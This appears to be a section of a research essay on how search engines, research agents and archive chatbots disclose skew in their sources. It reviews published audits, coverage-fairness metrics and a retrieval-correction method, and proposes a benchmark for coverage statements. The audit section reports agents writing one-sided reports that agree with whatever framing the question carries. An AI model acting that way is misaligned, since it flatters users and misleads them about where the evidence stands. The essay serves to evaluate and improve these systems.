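Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, propose a 16-item checklist for systematic reviews that use language models, to accompany PRISMA 2020. They based it partly on 888 papers about automating reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of papers on commercial software or similar products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of papers on language models.

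Authors would have to report the model, its version, the date they used it, and their prompts and settings. They would describe which documents the model received, how software processed them and whether it truncated any. They would also report how many records the model handled, how many of its decisions people checked, what errors they found and whether its output could have changed which studies the review included. More complex systems require more detail. For example, authors would describe a retrieval system's sources and thresholds, which would help an auditor investigate the retrieval gap.

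PRISMA-LLM is not an official PRISMA extension, and nobody has yet tested it with users. None of its 16 items covers unpublished studies, which fall under PRISMA 2020 instead. A team could therefore complete the checklist for a summary of the 12 drug trials without mentioning the eight that are missing.

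## What search engines, research agents and archive assistants tell their users

Medical reviewers who follow PRISMA describe where they searched and which results they could not find. Someone who asks a search engine a question usually gets a paragraph and a few links, with no account of what else the system could have read. Researchers have audited the sources, wording and citations of such answers. None of the audits below counted how often a system disclosed a skew in its sources, but they show what users currently receive.

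### The same question, different sources

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The systems were GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with and without web search; ordinary Google search; and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that sometimes appear above its results. As a further check, they ran the questions through Perplexity's search with a Grok model.

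The researchers listed the 100 websites that each system cited most. The list for GPT with search overlapped by 24% with the list for AI Overviews and by 25% with the list for ordinary Google results, while the two Google lists overlapped by 68%. Overlap is the number of websites on both lists divided by the number on either list, so 24% means that two lists share about 39 of their 100 websites, and 68% means about 81.

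The systems also favored different kinds of source. Encyclopedias and reference works made up 27% of GPT's sources, compared with 10% for AI Overviews and 11% for ordinary results. Social media and forums made up 0.1% of GPT's sources, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for ordinary results. The scarcity of forums matters a great deal when a user asks what people find hardest about living with an illness, though hardly at all when the question is about the date of a treaty. The systems' sources can't all be representative of the same population, but the comparison doesn't show which comes closest.

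### Fewer tentative words

Huang and colleagues also measured the share of tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", in each answer. The share was 40% lower for GPT with search and 60% lower for AI Overviews than for GPT without search. The last column below is the average share multiplied by the average length, a rough estimate of the number of tentative words per answer.

| System | Average length | Share of tentative words | Tentative words per answer |
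|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without search | 87 words | 2.5% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 140 words | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| Google AI Overviews | 83 words | 1.0% | 0.8 |
| Perplexity with Grok | 190 words | 2.2% | 4.1 |

GPT used about two tentative words per answer with or without search. Its answers with search were much longer, so those words made up a smaller share. AI Overviews contained fewer tentative words, but they come from a different model, and Google showed one for only 58% of the questions. Perplexity hedged almost as much as GPT without search, so adding search doesn't always reduce hedging. Words of certainty, such as "always", also became rarer, though less sharply than tentative ones.

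Less hedging weakens disclosure because readers use tone to judge how far to trust a summary. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely too heavily on AI output that lacks explicit signs of uncertainty. A reader who sees "The strikers blamed outside agitators" has less reason to ask whose letters are missing than one who sees "The surviving letters suggest that the strikers blamed outside agitators".

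But the number of tentative words doesn't measure disclosure. A system that has just found a reliable source for a date has good reason to stop hedging. A boilerplate caveat can also score higher than a more useful warning. The caveat quoted at the start uses "may" twice in 18 words. "Managers wrote 90 of these 100 letters" has no tentative words, but it is far more useful to a historian.

### One-sided reports from research agents

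*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited the search and research modes of public products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Perplexity and You.com with 303 questions. Of these, 168 were on contested issues and came from ProCon, the website that also supplied the arguments for MILLSTONE. A language model divided each answer into statements and labeled each statement as for, against or neutral. The researchers called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

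The table gives their results for the five research agents in August 2025. "Unsupported" is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. "Accurate citations" is the share of citations whose source supported the statement.

| Research agent | Statements per report | One-sided | Unsupported | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 142 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
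| You.com | 53 | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 30 | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 24 | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

(For Gemini's accurate citations, the paper's text gives 40.3% instead of 50.3%.)

The high rates of one-sidedness partly reflect the questions. One question, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", invites a one-sided answer. In one case from the paper, GPT-5 wrote one-sided reports for both versions of the same debate, each agreeing with the question. A user who already holds an opinion may therefore get a report that confirms it, with citations but no notice that the question's wording shaped the result.

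The measure is also easy for long reports to pass, because one opposing statement among 142 is enough. The strike summary at the start would pass too, since it gave both explanations, but a two-sided answer can still misstate how opinion was divided.

Copilot's results also show that an answer can sound careful without disclosing that it is one-sided. Nearly all of its answers to the debate questions were one-sided, but the model that graded them never rated a one-sided answer as strongly confident. For the five agents, between 0% and 19.6% of answers were both one-sided and strongly confident.

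The citation figures are less certain than they look. By default, the grading was done by GPT-5, which was also one of the products tested. On 100 checks of whether a source supported a statement, its judgments correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. Still, the differences between products are large enough that some are probably real.

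Newer agents have since replaced these. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, studied two agents built on more recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, but didn't repeat the DeepTRACE tests. They asked each agent 18 times to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, and recorded its searches, the sources it found and the sources it cited. Some prompts asked for special attention to growth. In the resulting reports that named a stronger company on growth, the OpenAI agent chose Microsoft, weighing growth against risk, and the Anthropic agent chose Alphabet, judging growth by speed. The user hadn't chosen either standard, and neither agent asked which one to use.

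According to the same records, Anthropic's agent never opened a page and based all 18 of its reports on search results alone, whereas OpenAI's went into official documents and looked for relevant passages there. A list of sources would not show this difference, and a coverage statement such as "this report draws on 20 sources" would mean something different for each agent. The statement should also give the number of pages the agent opened.

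### Assistants that answer from an archive

Archives have begun to offer similar tools for their own collections. Finn and Khosrowi discuss three in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*. The European Parliament's archives have Archibot, which uses Anthropic's Claude. The National Library of Luxembourg has a chatbot for eLuxemburgensia, its digitized collection of printed material. The US National Archives piloted Archie AI with its staff. All three use RAG, so they can search only what the institution has digitized.

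The European Parliament's question tool covers only part of the Parliament's archives. The archives hold more than five million items, according to their *2024 Jahresbericht* (annual report). The public can view about 3.2 million of them online, dating from 1952 to 2004, and the question tool covers the Parliament's activities from 1952 to 1994.

*Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (Delépine, 2025) describes how software then splits each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens. For each question, the system takes the 10 best results from a keyword search and the 20 best from a search by meaning. A second program ranks these 30 again and keeps at most eight, dropping any that score below 40% of the top result's score. Claude then writes an answer from the passages that remain.

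Eight documents may be plenty to establish when a debate took place, but they are very few for tracing how members' views of farm subsidies changed over 40 years, and a fluent answer looks the same in both cases. Delépine, who heads the archives, writes that this method grounds answers in the sources and so avoids the invented facts common in generative AI. Even if that were always true, it would address only the writing gap. The answer would still depend on which eight documents the search selected and which items the archive had digitized.

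Finn and Khosrowi observe that the assistants' answers sometimes include warnings about possible bias in the selected documents and make it clear that they are based only on those documents. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a deployed system reporting skew without being asked. But Finn and Khosrowi don't say how often this happened or quote the warnings, which may have been specific to the documents or boilerplate.

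### How institutions present the tools

The institutions' own descriptions of these tools direct users' attention away from skew in the sources. On its home page, the Archives of the European Parliament invites people to "chat directly with the Archive's documents". Archie AI called itself an "Expert Archivist". Luxembourg's library suggested that users ask for a summary of what happened on 1 January 1944. Germany was occupying Luxembourg at the time and controlled its legal press, so a summary of the newspapers would largely reflect what the occupiers allowed.

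Finn and Khosrowi argue that this kind of presentation hides how archives form and may lead people to believe that documents offer a direct view of the past, that a digital collection is complete, that an archive is tidy and that a historical question has one answer. As evidence, they quote a LinkedIn user who, commenting on Archibot's launch, was pleased that history was now available in a way that "is not filtered, not opinionated". A few comments show that some people drew that conclusion, but they can't show how common the belief is.

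Finn and Khosrowi accept that people misunderstood archives long before chatbots existed, but they argue that archive assistants make the problem worse because they are more opaque and more prone to error than the experts whose work they seem to do. Opacity is the stronger reason here. An archivist can explain why a box is missing, and even a list of search results lets the user see how little the search found. A written answer gives the user what Finn and Khosrowi, borrowing a phrase from the writer Ayşegül Savaş, call "the illusion of a full vantage point".

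The Parliament also seems to have expected specialists to use the tool. *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group critical of the project, quotes internal documents the group obtained, in which the expected users are researchers, archivists and historians. According to the report, the Parliament didn't assess the tool for the general public, though anyone can use it through the Parliament's website. Members of the public usually won't know that they need the missing source criticism, which a historian might supply.

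Finn and Khosrowi propose several remedies:

- Institutions should state what the tool is for, which documents it draws on and what its limits are. They should do so in announcements and training materials as well as on the page itself.
- They should separate finding documents from interpreting them, and warn that interpretations need more checking.
- They could call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an "answer".
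- They should publish how they built and tested the system, and let researchers download their conversations.

The example given for the second item in such a notice, the documents, is based on a 2024 article about Archibot, which uses at most ten documents per answer, drawn from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. Stating these figures is much better than a general warning because it gives the user a sense of scale, but it doesn't show which way the selection leans. To learn that, a user would need to know how the 75,000 files differ from the rest.

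Figures like these also go out of date. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* puts the collection at over 2.1 million documents. The archives' home page gives over two million for 1952 to 1984, plus 580,000 parliamentary questions, while the annual report gives 3.2 million for a longer period. The system should therefore take the numbers from its own index when it answers, and print the date.

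### Where to put a warning

A warning can appear on the page around the tool, in the answer or with the list of sources. Luxembourg's library puts its warning on the page, in small print that describes its chatbot as an "experimental feature" that "may give you inaccurate information". This covers mistakes but not missing documents. The Parliament has a disclaimer about how Archibot works, which users can show or hide, and a separate tab with a technical account of the data. In the instructions for the search box, it asks for questions about 1952 to 1994 and debates from 1999 to 2004. This is its most useful notice about coverage, because a user can infer from the dates that they shouldn't rely on the tool for the Parliament of 1997.

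| Place | What it suits | Main weakness | Evidence about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page | Limits that apply to every question, such as dates | The text is the same whatever the user asks | Finn and Khosrowi consider its effect unclear |
| The answer | The effect of a gap on a particular claim | The model has to get it right each time | Indirect, from experiments with numbers and colored balls |
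| The source list | Counts by author, date and type | Users may never look at it | Few users click on cited sources |

A Pew Research Center study of Google users, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI summary appeared. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Participants in another study, cited by Sharma and Suchdev, also clicked on few citations when using AI answer engines. Hardly any users will therefore see a warning that they can reach only by opening a source, though they may read the names in a source list without opening any of the sources.

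A list of sources can look broader than the evidence behind the text, so even users who read it can get the wrong impression. In the DeepTRACE audit, You.com's research agent listed an average of 57 sources per report and left two-thirds of them uncited. AI Overviews cited forums such as Reddit, but by Huang and colleagues' measure the summaries reflected those pages much less than they reflected the other cited sources.

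None of these audits tested whether people notice a warning or change their minds because of it. Finn and Khosrowi doubt that disclaimers help much, since a user without independent knowledge can't tell which answer is inaccurate. The urn experiment described earlier supports their doubt, because people corrected their guesses only when given the exact selection rule. On this evidence, the best choice is a specific warning inside the answer, which is also the only place where a user who reads just the summary will see it.

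Suppose someone asks Archibot how the Parliament viewed nuclear power in the 1970s, and the search selects seven questions from individual members and one resolution. The answer could begin:

> This answer draws on eight documents, the most the assistant uses for any answer. Seven are questions from individual members and one is a resolution. The answer is therefore a better guide to what some members asked about nuclear power than to what the majority supported.

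Delépine reports that the archive stores each document's type and year with its text, so code could produce the counts from the catalogue data. The model would only have to write the last sentence. The page could give the dates the tool covers, and the source list could show the full breakdown.

### What an outsider cannot see

An outside observer can record which pages a system cites, but not which others it could have cited. If 16 of the 20 pages cited in a report favor a proposed law, most pages on the web may favor it too, or the search may have picked too many from that side. As with the letters from the two towns, readers can't tell which from the report alone. Xiao and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had fixed the pool of documents in advance.

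If a report carries no warning about skewed sources, the system may have missed a skew, or there may have been none. Counting warnings therefore shows how often a product gives them, but not how often it should. Comparing products doesn't solve this, since two systems with different sources could both be skewed. The products also keep changing. Huang and colleagues ran their questions from one location at one time, and had no access to the model version or search process behind AI Overviews.

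Records of an agent's searches help to some extent. They let Sharma and Suchdev compare the sources each search returned with those the report cited, which would reveal whether the agent had found opposing evidence and left it out. They couldn't see pages the search engine never returned.

Archives are better placed to measure this skew than search companies' critics, because they know what they hold. The Parliament's staff could take a few hundred real questions (users submitted 7,865 in 2024), record the 30 results and the final eight for each, and compare their dates, types and languages with those of everything the tool can search. They could then compare the searchable documents with the catalogue of all five million items. This audit would measure the retrieval gap and the effect of digitization, but not what never reached the archive. By the end of 2024, only 33 former members had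 given it any of their private papers.

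## How to score a statement about source coverage

A coverage statement can contain a false warning about a sound corpus, the wrong missing group, or an estimate that is worse than none. Researchers have measured how fairly a summary treats its source documents and have a method for estimating what a research agent's search left out. Testing the coverage statement itself requires corpora whose make-up is known in advance.

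### Measures that stop at the documents

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, proposed two measures of how fairly a summary treats different groups of documents. An older measure required the summary's sentences to reflect each group's share of the documents, which works badly when documents repeat each other. If two-thirds of a hotel's reviews praise the view, a proportional summary has to keep repeating that praise. One of the new measures, Equal Coverage, uses the probability that a random document from a group supports a random claim in the summary. In a fair summary, that probability is the same for every group.

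To calculate it, software splits the summary into simple claims, and a model estimates the probability that each document supports each claim. Let *p* be the average of these probabilities over all the documents, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ the averages for each of *k* groups. Then

Equal Coverage = (|*p* − *p*₁| + … + |*p* − *p*ₖ|) / *k*.

Zero is perfectly fair, and higher scores are less fair.

The strike summary gives two explanations, outside agitators and a wage cut, and every letter supports exactly one of them. Coverage is therefore 0.5 for managers, for workers and overall, so the summary that misled the historian gets a perfect Equal Coverage score of zero. Suppose the model adds a third claim, that the agitators came by train, which is supported by 45 managers' letters and no workers' letters. Coverage is still 0.5 for managers (135 of 270 letter-claim pairs), but falls to 0.33 for workers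 (10 of 30) and 0.48 overall (145 of 300). The Equal Coverage score rises to about 0.08.

The measure has detected a writing gap, but it can't detect the collection gap. If the historian recovered the 300 lost letters and they resembled the surviving ones, each letter would still support exactly one of the two original explanations, so the score would still be zero. Yet it would no longer be true that most correspondents blamed agitators.

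Coverage Parity applies to a whole set of summaries by one system. For each document, it takes the difference between that document's coverage and the average for its own summary. It then averages those differences within each group, across all the summaries, and takes the mean of the absolute values of the group averages. Suppose two systems each summarize 100 collections, half managers' letters and half workers'. One always covers managers' letters at 0.6 and workers' at 0.4. The other does this in half its summaries and the reverse in the rest. Both have an average Equal Coverage of 0.1, but Coverage Parity is 0.1 for the first system and zero for the second, because the second system's differences cancel out within each group.

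Li and colleagues tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024. Most gave extra coverage to negative product reviews, and most also favored right-leaning news articles but left-leaning Twitter posts. On the product reviews, almost all also tended to favor whichever opinion dominated the input, so a summary may exaggerate a skew already in the corpus. As a check, people judged 25 review summaries on which Equal Coverage and the older measure gave different results, and their judgments matched Equal Coverage on 17.

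Another approach is to count how many questions a summary answers. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 245 sets of ten news articles. Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 48% to 59% when software chose a varied set of key points before the model wrote the summary. But every question had an answer somewhere in the articles, so a viewpoint missing from all ten could not lower the score.

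### Whether a report states its scope

One benchmark, *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scores part of a coverage statement. *DEER* set research agents 50 report-writing tasks, and a model judge marked each report from 1 to 10 on 101 items. Some items concern "scope", meaning whether a report specifies what it includes and excludes, along with its assumptions and limitations, and keeps to them throughout. Scope scores were particularly low, and the agents often failed to make clear what their reports did and did not cover. The five agents averaged between 4.2 and 4.8 out of 10 on how well their reports fulfilled the request, the broader category that includes scope.

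A report can get a high scope score without disclosing a skew. "This report covers British newspapers from 1860 to 1900" is a clear statement of scope, but a reader can't learn from it that the archive has too many Liberal papers. The benchmark's measure of source diversity has a similar limit. It penalizes reports that rely on a few documents, so a report based on 90 letters from 90 managers would score well even though all its sources are managers.

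Disclosure also needs a separate score from the quality of the research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent estimating the carbon footprint of argan oil. After one failed search for production data, it substituted figures for rapeseed and coconut without trying the standard databases, and it disclosed the substitution under "limitations". With separate scores, the agent would get credit for admitting the gap but lose points for not trying harder to fill it.

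### Estimating what a search left out

To check a research agent's coverage statement, an auditor has to measure the retrieval gap. Xiao and colleagues estimate it with a method called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). They score every document in a fixed candidate pool from −1 (against a claim) to 1 (for it). The target is the average score for the whole pool. They use CESS to estimate the target from the Opened Mean, which is the average score for the documents that the agent read.

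In a pool of ten documents, five score 1 and five score −1, so the target is zero. An agent opens one document, with a 16% chance of opening each supporting document and a 4% chance of opening each opposing document. On average, the Opened Mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

An auditor who knows the probabilities can correct this by dividing the opened document's score by the product of the pool size and the document's chance of selection. A supporting document then counts as 1/(10 × 0.16) = 0.625 and an opposing one as −1/(10 × 0.04) = −2.5. The average is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is correct. But any single search gives either 0.625 or −2.5, and −2.5 is outside the scale.

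CESS reduces these swings in two ways. Before the search, a separate model predicts the score of every document in the pool from features that are visible without opening it, and CESS corrects only the prediction's error. If the predictions are 0.5 for supporting documents and −0.5 for opposing ones, their average is zero, and the two possible estimates shrink to 0.31 and −1.25. The full formula is

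estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*).

Here *m̄* is the average prediction for the pool, *K* the maximum number of rounds and *N* the number of documents. The sum runs over the documents opened, where *Y* is a document's actual score, *m* its predicted score, *p* its probability of selection and *s* the probability that the search would last until the round in which it was opened. The formula includes *s* because what an agent reads may lead it to stop early. If the probabilities are right and none is zero, the estimate equals the target on average, no matter how poor the predictions are.

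The other way is shrinkage, which keeps only part of the correction. Keeping half turns 0.31 and −1.25 into 0.16 and −0.63. Shrinkage makes the results of a short search less erratic, but it also leaves more of the prediction's error in them.

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical reviews, with two models each searching for four rounds. They also tested it on Open Deep Research, a public agent, which searched for evidence on 36 debate topics. The main results for this agent use only the first two documents it selected in each search. The table gives the average distance from the target.

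| Method | Medical questions | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.229 |

CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical questions and by 60.1% for the public agent. The medical result is better evidence for the method, because CESS beat both of its components there. Without shrinkage, the correction was less accurate than averaging the documents read. For the public agent, most of the improvement came from prediction alone, and the agent's own reading added little.

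Even after correction, the estimate for the public agent fell into the wrong category (for, against or neutral) in 31% of searches, down from 49%. In a further test with up to ten rounds, a much simpler method, moving the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way toward the average answer for other questions, had a lower error than CESS (0.243 against 0.310). CESS was less affected by the order of the search results, which is an advantage in an audit, but an auditor should run the simpler method too.

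### A corrected estimate does not measure the search

Xiao and colleagues prove that CESS can't be used to compare search policies, the rules by which an agent selects documents and decides when to stop. Suppose a second agent searches the same ten documents with the opposite preference, so that its Opened Mean averages −0.6. Changing the policy has moved the evidence by 1.2, which is more than half the scale. But the better a method corrects for the policy, the less of the policy's effect remains in its results. A method that corrects both searches to the true average gives zero for each, so the difference between them is also zero.

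To measure that effect, a researcher has to run both policies on the same pool and compare what the agents read. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, varying whether the agent chose its documents or received random ones, and whether it decided when to stop or continued for ten rounds. The differences between corrected estimates correlated at only 0.27 and 0.24 with the directly measured effects of letting the agent choose. An auditor can therefore use CESS to support a statement such as "the documents read favor the claim more than the pool does", but needs paired runs to say that the search policy caused the difference.

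For either purpose, the system must keep more than a list of sources. CESS needs these records:

- every document in the candidate pool, with its predicted score from before the search
- the query, the order of the results and each document's probability of selection in every round
- the document selected, and its actual score
- the probability of continuing after each round

Outsiders can't reconstruct the selection probabilities from a finished report. Xiao and colleagues obtained them by replacing the public agent's search tool with one that selected documents at random, using known probabilities of about 1% or more. If an agent always opens the top result, no other document can be selected, and only the worst-case bound described earlier is available. In a simulation where a search could reach 3.6% of the documents on average, the bound always contained the right answer, but it covered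 almost the whole scale.

### A proposal for a direct test

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark that scores whether summaries disclose a skew in their sources. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) come closest in *INCONVENIENT*, but they use tables of data instead of texts. They treat each of 200 datasets as a population and draw samples that exaggerate, weaken or reverse a relationship in it. In one experiment, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the relationships found in 300 such samples and asked which looked suspicious. The five it ranked most suspicious included, on average, 37.4% of the five most distorted relationships, against 16.8% by chance. So general knowledge can help a model notice a skew. But every sample was skewed and the model was asked to look for problems, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would report a skew that wasn't there, or report a real one without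 being asked.

The following design is therefore a proposal, although most of its parts have precedents.

1. Find 100 complete collections, such as all the responses to 100 public consultations, and record each writer's group and opinion.
2. Draw two corpora of equal size from each collection. For the balanced corpus, choose responses at random. For the skewed one, choose some groups at a higher rate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) used this technique on ratings of chatbots' answers, selecting answers that users had rejected about twice as often as the rest.
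3. Supply a provenance note or an outside list with each corpus, in the same format for both versions. Without one, even a perfect reader might be unable to tell them apart, as with the letters from the two towns. A separate set of corpora should have no such record, and there the right response is that the documents don't settle the matter.
4. Request each summary twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an added question about the sources. *ConflictScore* (2026) has a similar pair of prompts for reports, one of them plain and the other asking for caution and for all perspectives.

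"Balanced" here means that the corpus matches its collection, not that it has equal numbers from each side. Half of the collections should be lopsided themselves, which gives four combinations:

| Make-up of the corpus | Collection is 50% businesses | Collection is 90% businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% businesses | Balanced | Skewed |
| 90% businesses | Skewed | Balanced |

With equal numbers of each combination, a model that warns whenever one group dominates will be right half the time, because it responds to imbalance rather than skew.

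### Scoring detection

A warning about a skewed corpus is a hit, and a warning about a balanced one is a false alarm. Here are four possible results for 100 skewed and 100 balanced corpora:

| Model's behavior | Hits | False alarms | Difference | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Warns at random, 60% of the time | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50% |
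| Warns selectively | 60 | 10 | 50 | 86% |

The model that always warns catches every skewed corpus, but a reader learns nothing from its warnings, because they would have appeared anyway. The selective model misses 40 skewed corpora, yet its warnings are informative. They are six times as likely when a corpus is skewed as when it isn't. (With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 50 points runs from about 39 to 61. That is enough to show that the model discriminates, but not to separate it from a rival with 65 hits.)

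A warning's usefulness to a reader also depends on how common skew is outside the test. Suppose 80 of every 100 corpora that people summarize are skewed. The selective model would warn about 48 of those and two of the other 20, so 96% of its warnings would be right. But 32 of the 50 corpora it didn't warn about, or 64%, would also be skewed, so the absence of a warning would not be reassuring. If only ten in 100 were skewed, 40% of its warnings would be right, and about 5% of the corpora without a warning would be skewed. A benchmark should therefore publish both the hits and the false alarms.

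The prompted runs also need to be scored on both hits and false alarms. If the added question raised the selective model to 85 hits and 60 false alarms, the model would catch more skews, but the difference between its hits and false alarms would fall from 50 points to 25. Earlier work on false assumptions found that prompting can have this side effect.

### Scoring direction, size and usefulness

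For direction, the scorer checks whether the statement correctly identifies the over-represented group and which way the summary's conclusion leans. Each group should be over-represented in half the skewed corpora. Otherwise a model could succeed by always reporting that the group people usually expect to be missing is under-represented.

That shortcut can fail badly in real data. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a model used published research on disaster surveys to rank the groups that a survey after Hurricane Milton was most likely to under-represent. The researchers compared its ranking with census figures for Florida. The rank correlation was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The model correctly placed Hispanic respondents among the most under-represented, but it put Black respondents first, even though their share of the sample was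 within one percentage point of their share of the state's adults.

The test should also include some corpora where the missing people agree with everyone else. For these, a good statement would say that the main finding still holds.

The size of the skew is easier to score because the experimenter has the whole collection. Suppose 80% of the documents in a corpus support a plan, but only 50% of those in the collection do. A model that estimates 55% for the collection has cut the error from 30 percentage points to five. The scorer should apply the same rule to corpora that match the collection, where a model that lowers an accurate 80% to 60% has added an error of 20 points.

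If the model gives a range instead, the score has to reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones, or "between 0% and 100%" would always get the best score. A standard rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, and lower scores are better. With a true value of 50%, a range of 40% to 65% scores 25, a range of 0% to 100% scores 100, and a range of 60% to 70% scores 10 + 20 × 10 = 210. If the model has no record to estimate the size from, it should give only the worst-case bound or no figure.

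Measuring usefulness requires human readers. Each would read a summary with the model's coverage statement, a boilerplate caveat or neither, then estimate how opinion was divided in the whole collection. A useful statement brings these estimates closer to the truth for skewed corpora without making them less accurate for balanced ones. A statement could do well on the first three scores and still not be useful, perhaps because readers don't connect it to the figure it qualifies.

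The four scores should be reported as separate counts out of the same 100 skewed corpora, which are more informative than an average. For example, a model might warn about the skew in 60, name the right direction for 45 and improve the estimate for 20. A developer could see from those counts that the model fails at arithmetic more often than at noticing the skew, and might hand the calculation to ordinary code.

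### Where the test could mislead

With hundreds of summaries, another model will probably have to decide whether each one contains a warning, and its judgments may be biased. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an "explanation bias", in which judges prefer answers that include explanations even if these add little, so a long boilerplate caveat could be scored too favorably. The examples in a judge's prompt can also shift its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose prompt contained mostly examples marked "yes" accepted about 82% of the answers in each of two datasets. That was about 27 and 16 points more, respectively, than with comparable examples that didn't favor either verdict, and its agreement with people was no better.

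A judge that is too quick to credit warnings makes models look less selective than they are. If it finds a warning in a fifth of the summaries that contain none, a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% become 68% and 28%, and the difference falls from 50 points to 40.

The wording of the judge's question can reduce the problem. *RubricAtlas* (2026) compared two model judges on the same reports. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.71 on whether required content was present, but a median of 0.16 on individual rules about flawed arguments. So "Does the summary say that businesses are over-represented?" is a better question than "Is the discussion of the sources adequate?" The judge should answer it for both versions without being told which is skewed. Han and colleagues also found that five judges agreed more closely once experts had listed what each report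 should contain, and the designer of this test already has such a list.

A further check is to move a coverage statement to the summary of a different corpus and have the judge score it again. A specific statement should lose most of its marks, while a boilerplate caveat would fit just as well. If the marks barely change, the judge is giving credit just for including a caveat.

Models may also recognize a collection from their training, or guess its skew from the subject alone. *DSGym* (2026) reports that agents answered many questions about datasets correctly without the data. On one benchmark, withholding the files lowered their performance by an average of only 40.5%. The direct test should therefore include runs in which the model receives the topic but no documents. If it names the same missing group in those runs, its correct answers come from general knowledge. That knowledge is useful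 to a historian, but it doesn't show that the model can detect skew in an unfamiliar archive.

Changing names, places and dates would make a known collection harder to recognize. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that accuracy on law questions dropped by 19.8 percentage points when the questions referred to things indirectly, which suggests models had partly relied on familiar wording. A model would be even less likely to recognize an unpublished collection. Invented collections would be the easiest to control, but letters written by a model may be more uniform than real ones, which may make a skew easier to notice.

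The hardest problem is choosing the population. The test treats a complete set of consultation responses as the truth, but those responses come only from people who chose to reply. An experimenter can score a model on documents removed from the collection, but not on responses that were never written. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, has the same problem because it relies on published writing, which mostly reflects the experience of elites. It acknowledges that a benchmark for a random sample of people from the streets of 1850 would be "very difficult indeed to construct".

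Even with perfect records, people can disagree about the right standard, as the three standards for Victorian newspapers showed. In the prompted runs, the experimenter can name the population in the question. The plain prompt is harder to score, because "What did people think of the plan?" could refer to everyone who responded or to everyone in the town. The scorer should accept any sensible population that the summary names, such as "the people who responded", and mark the statement against it.
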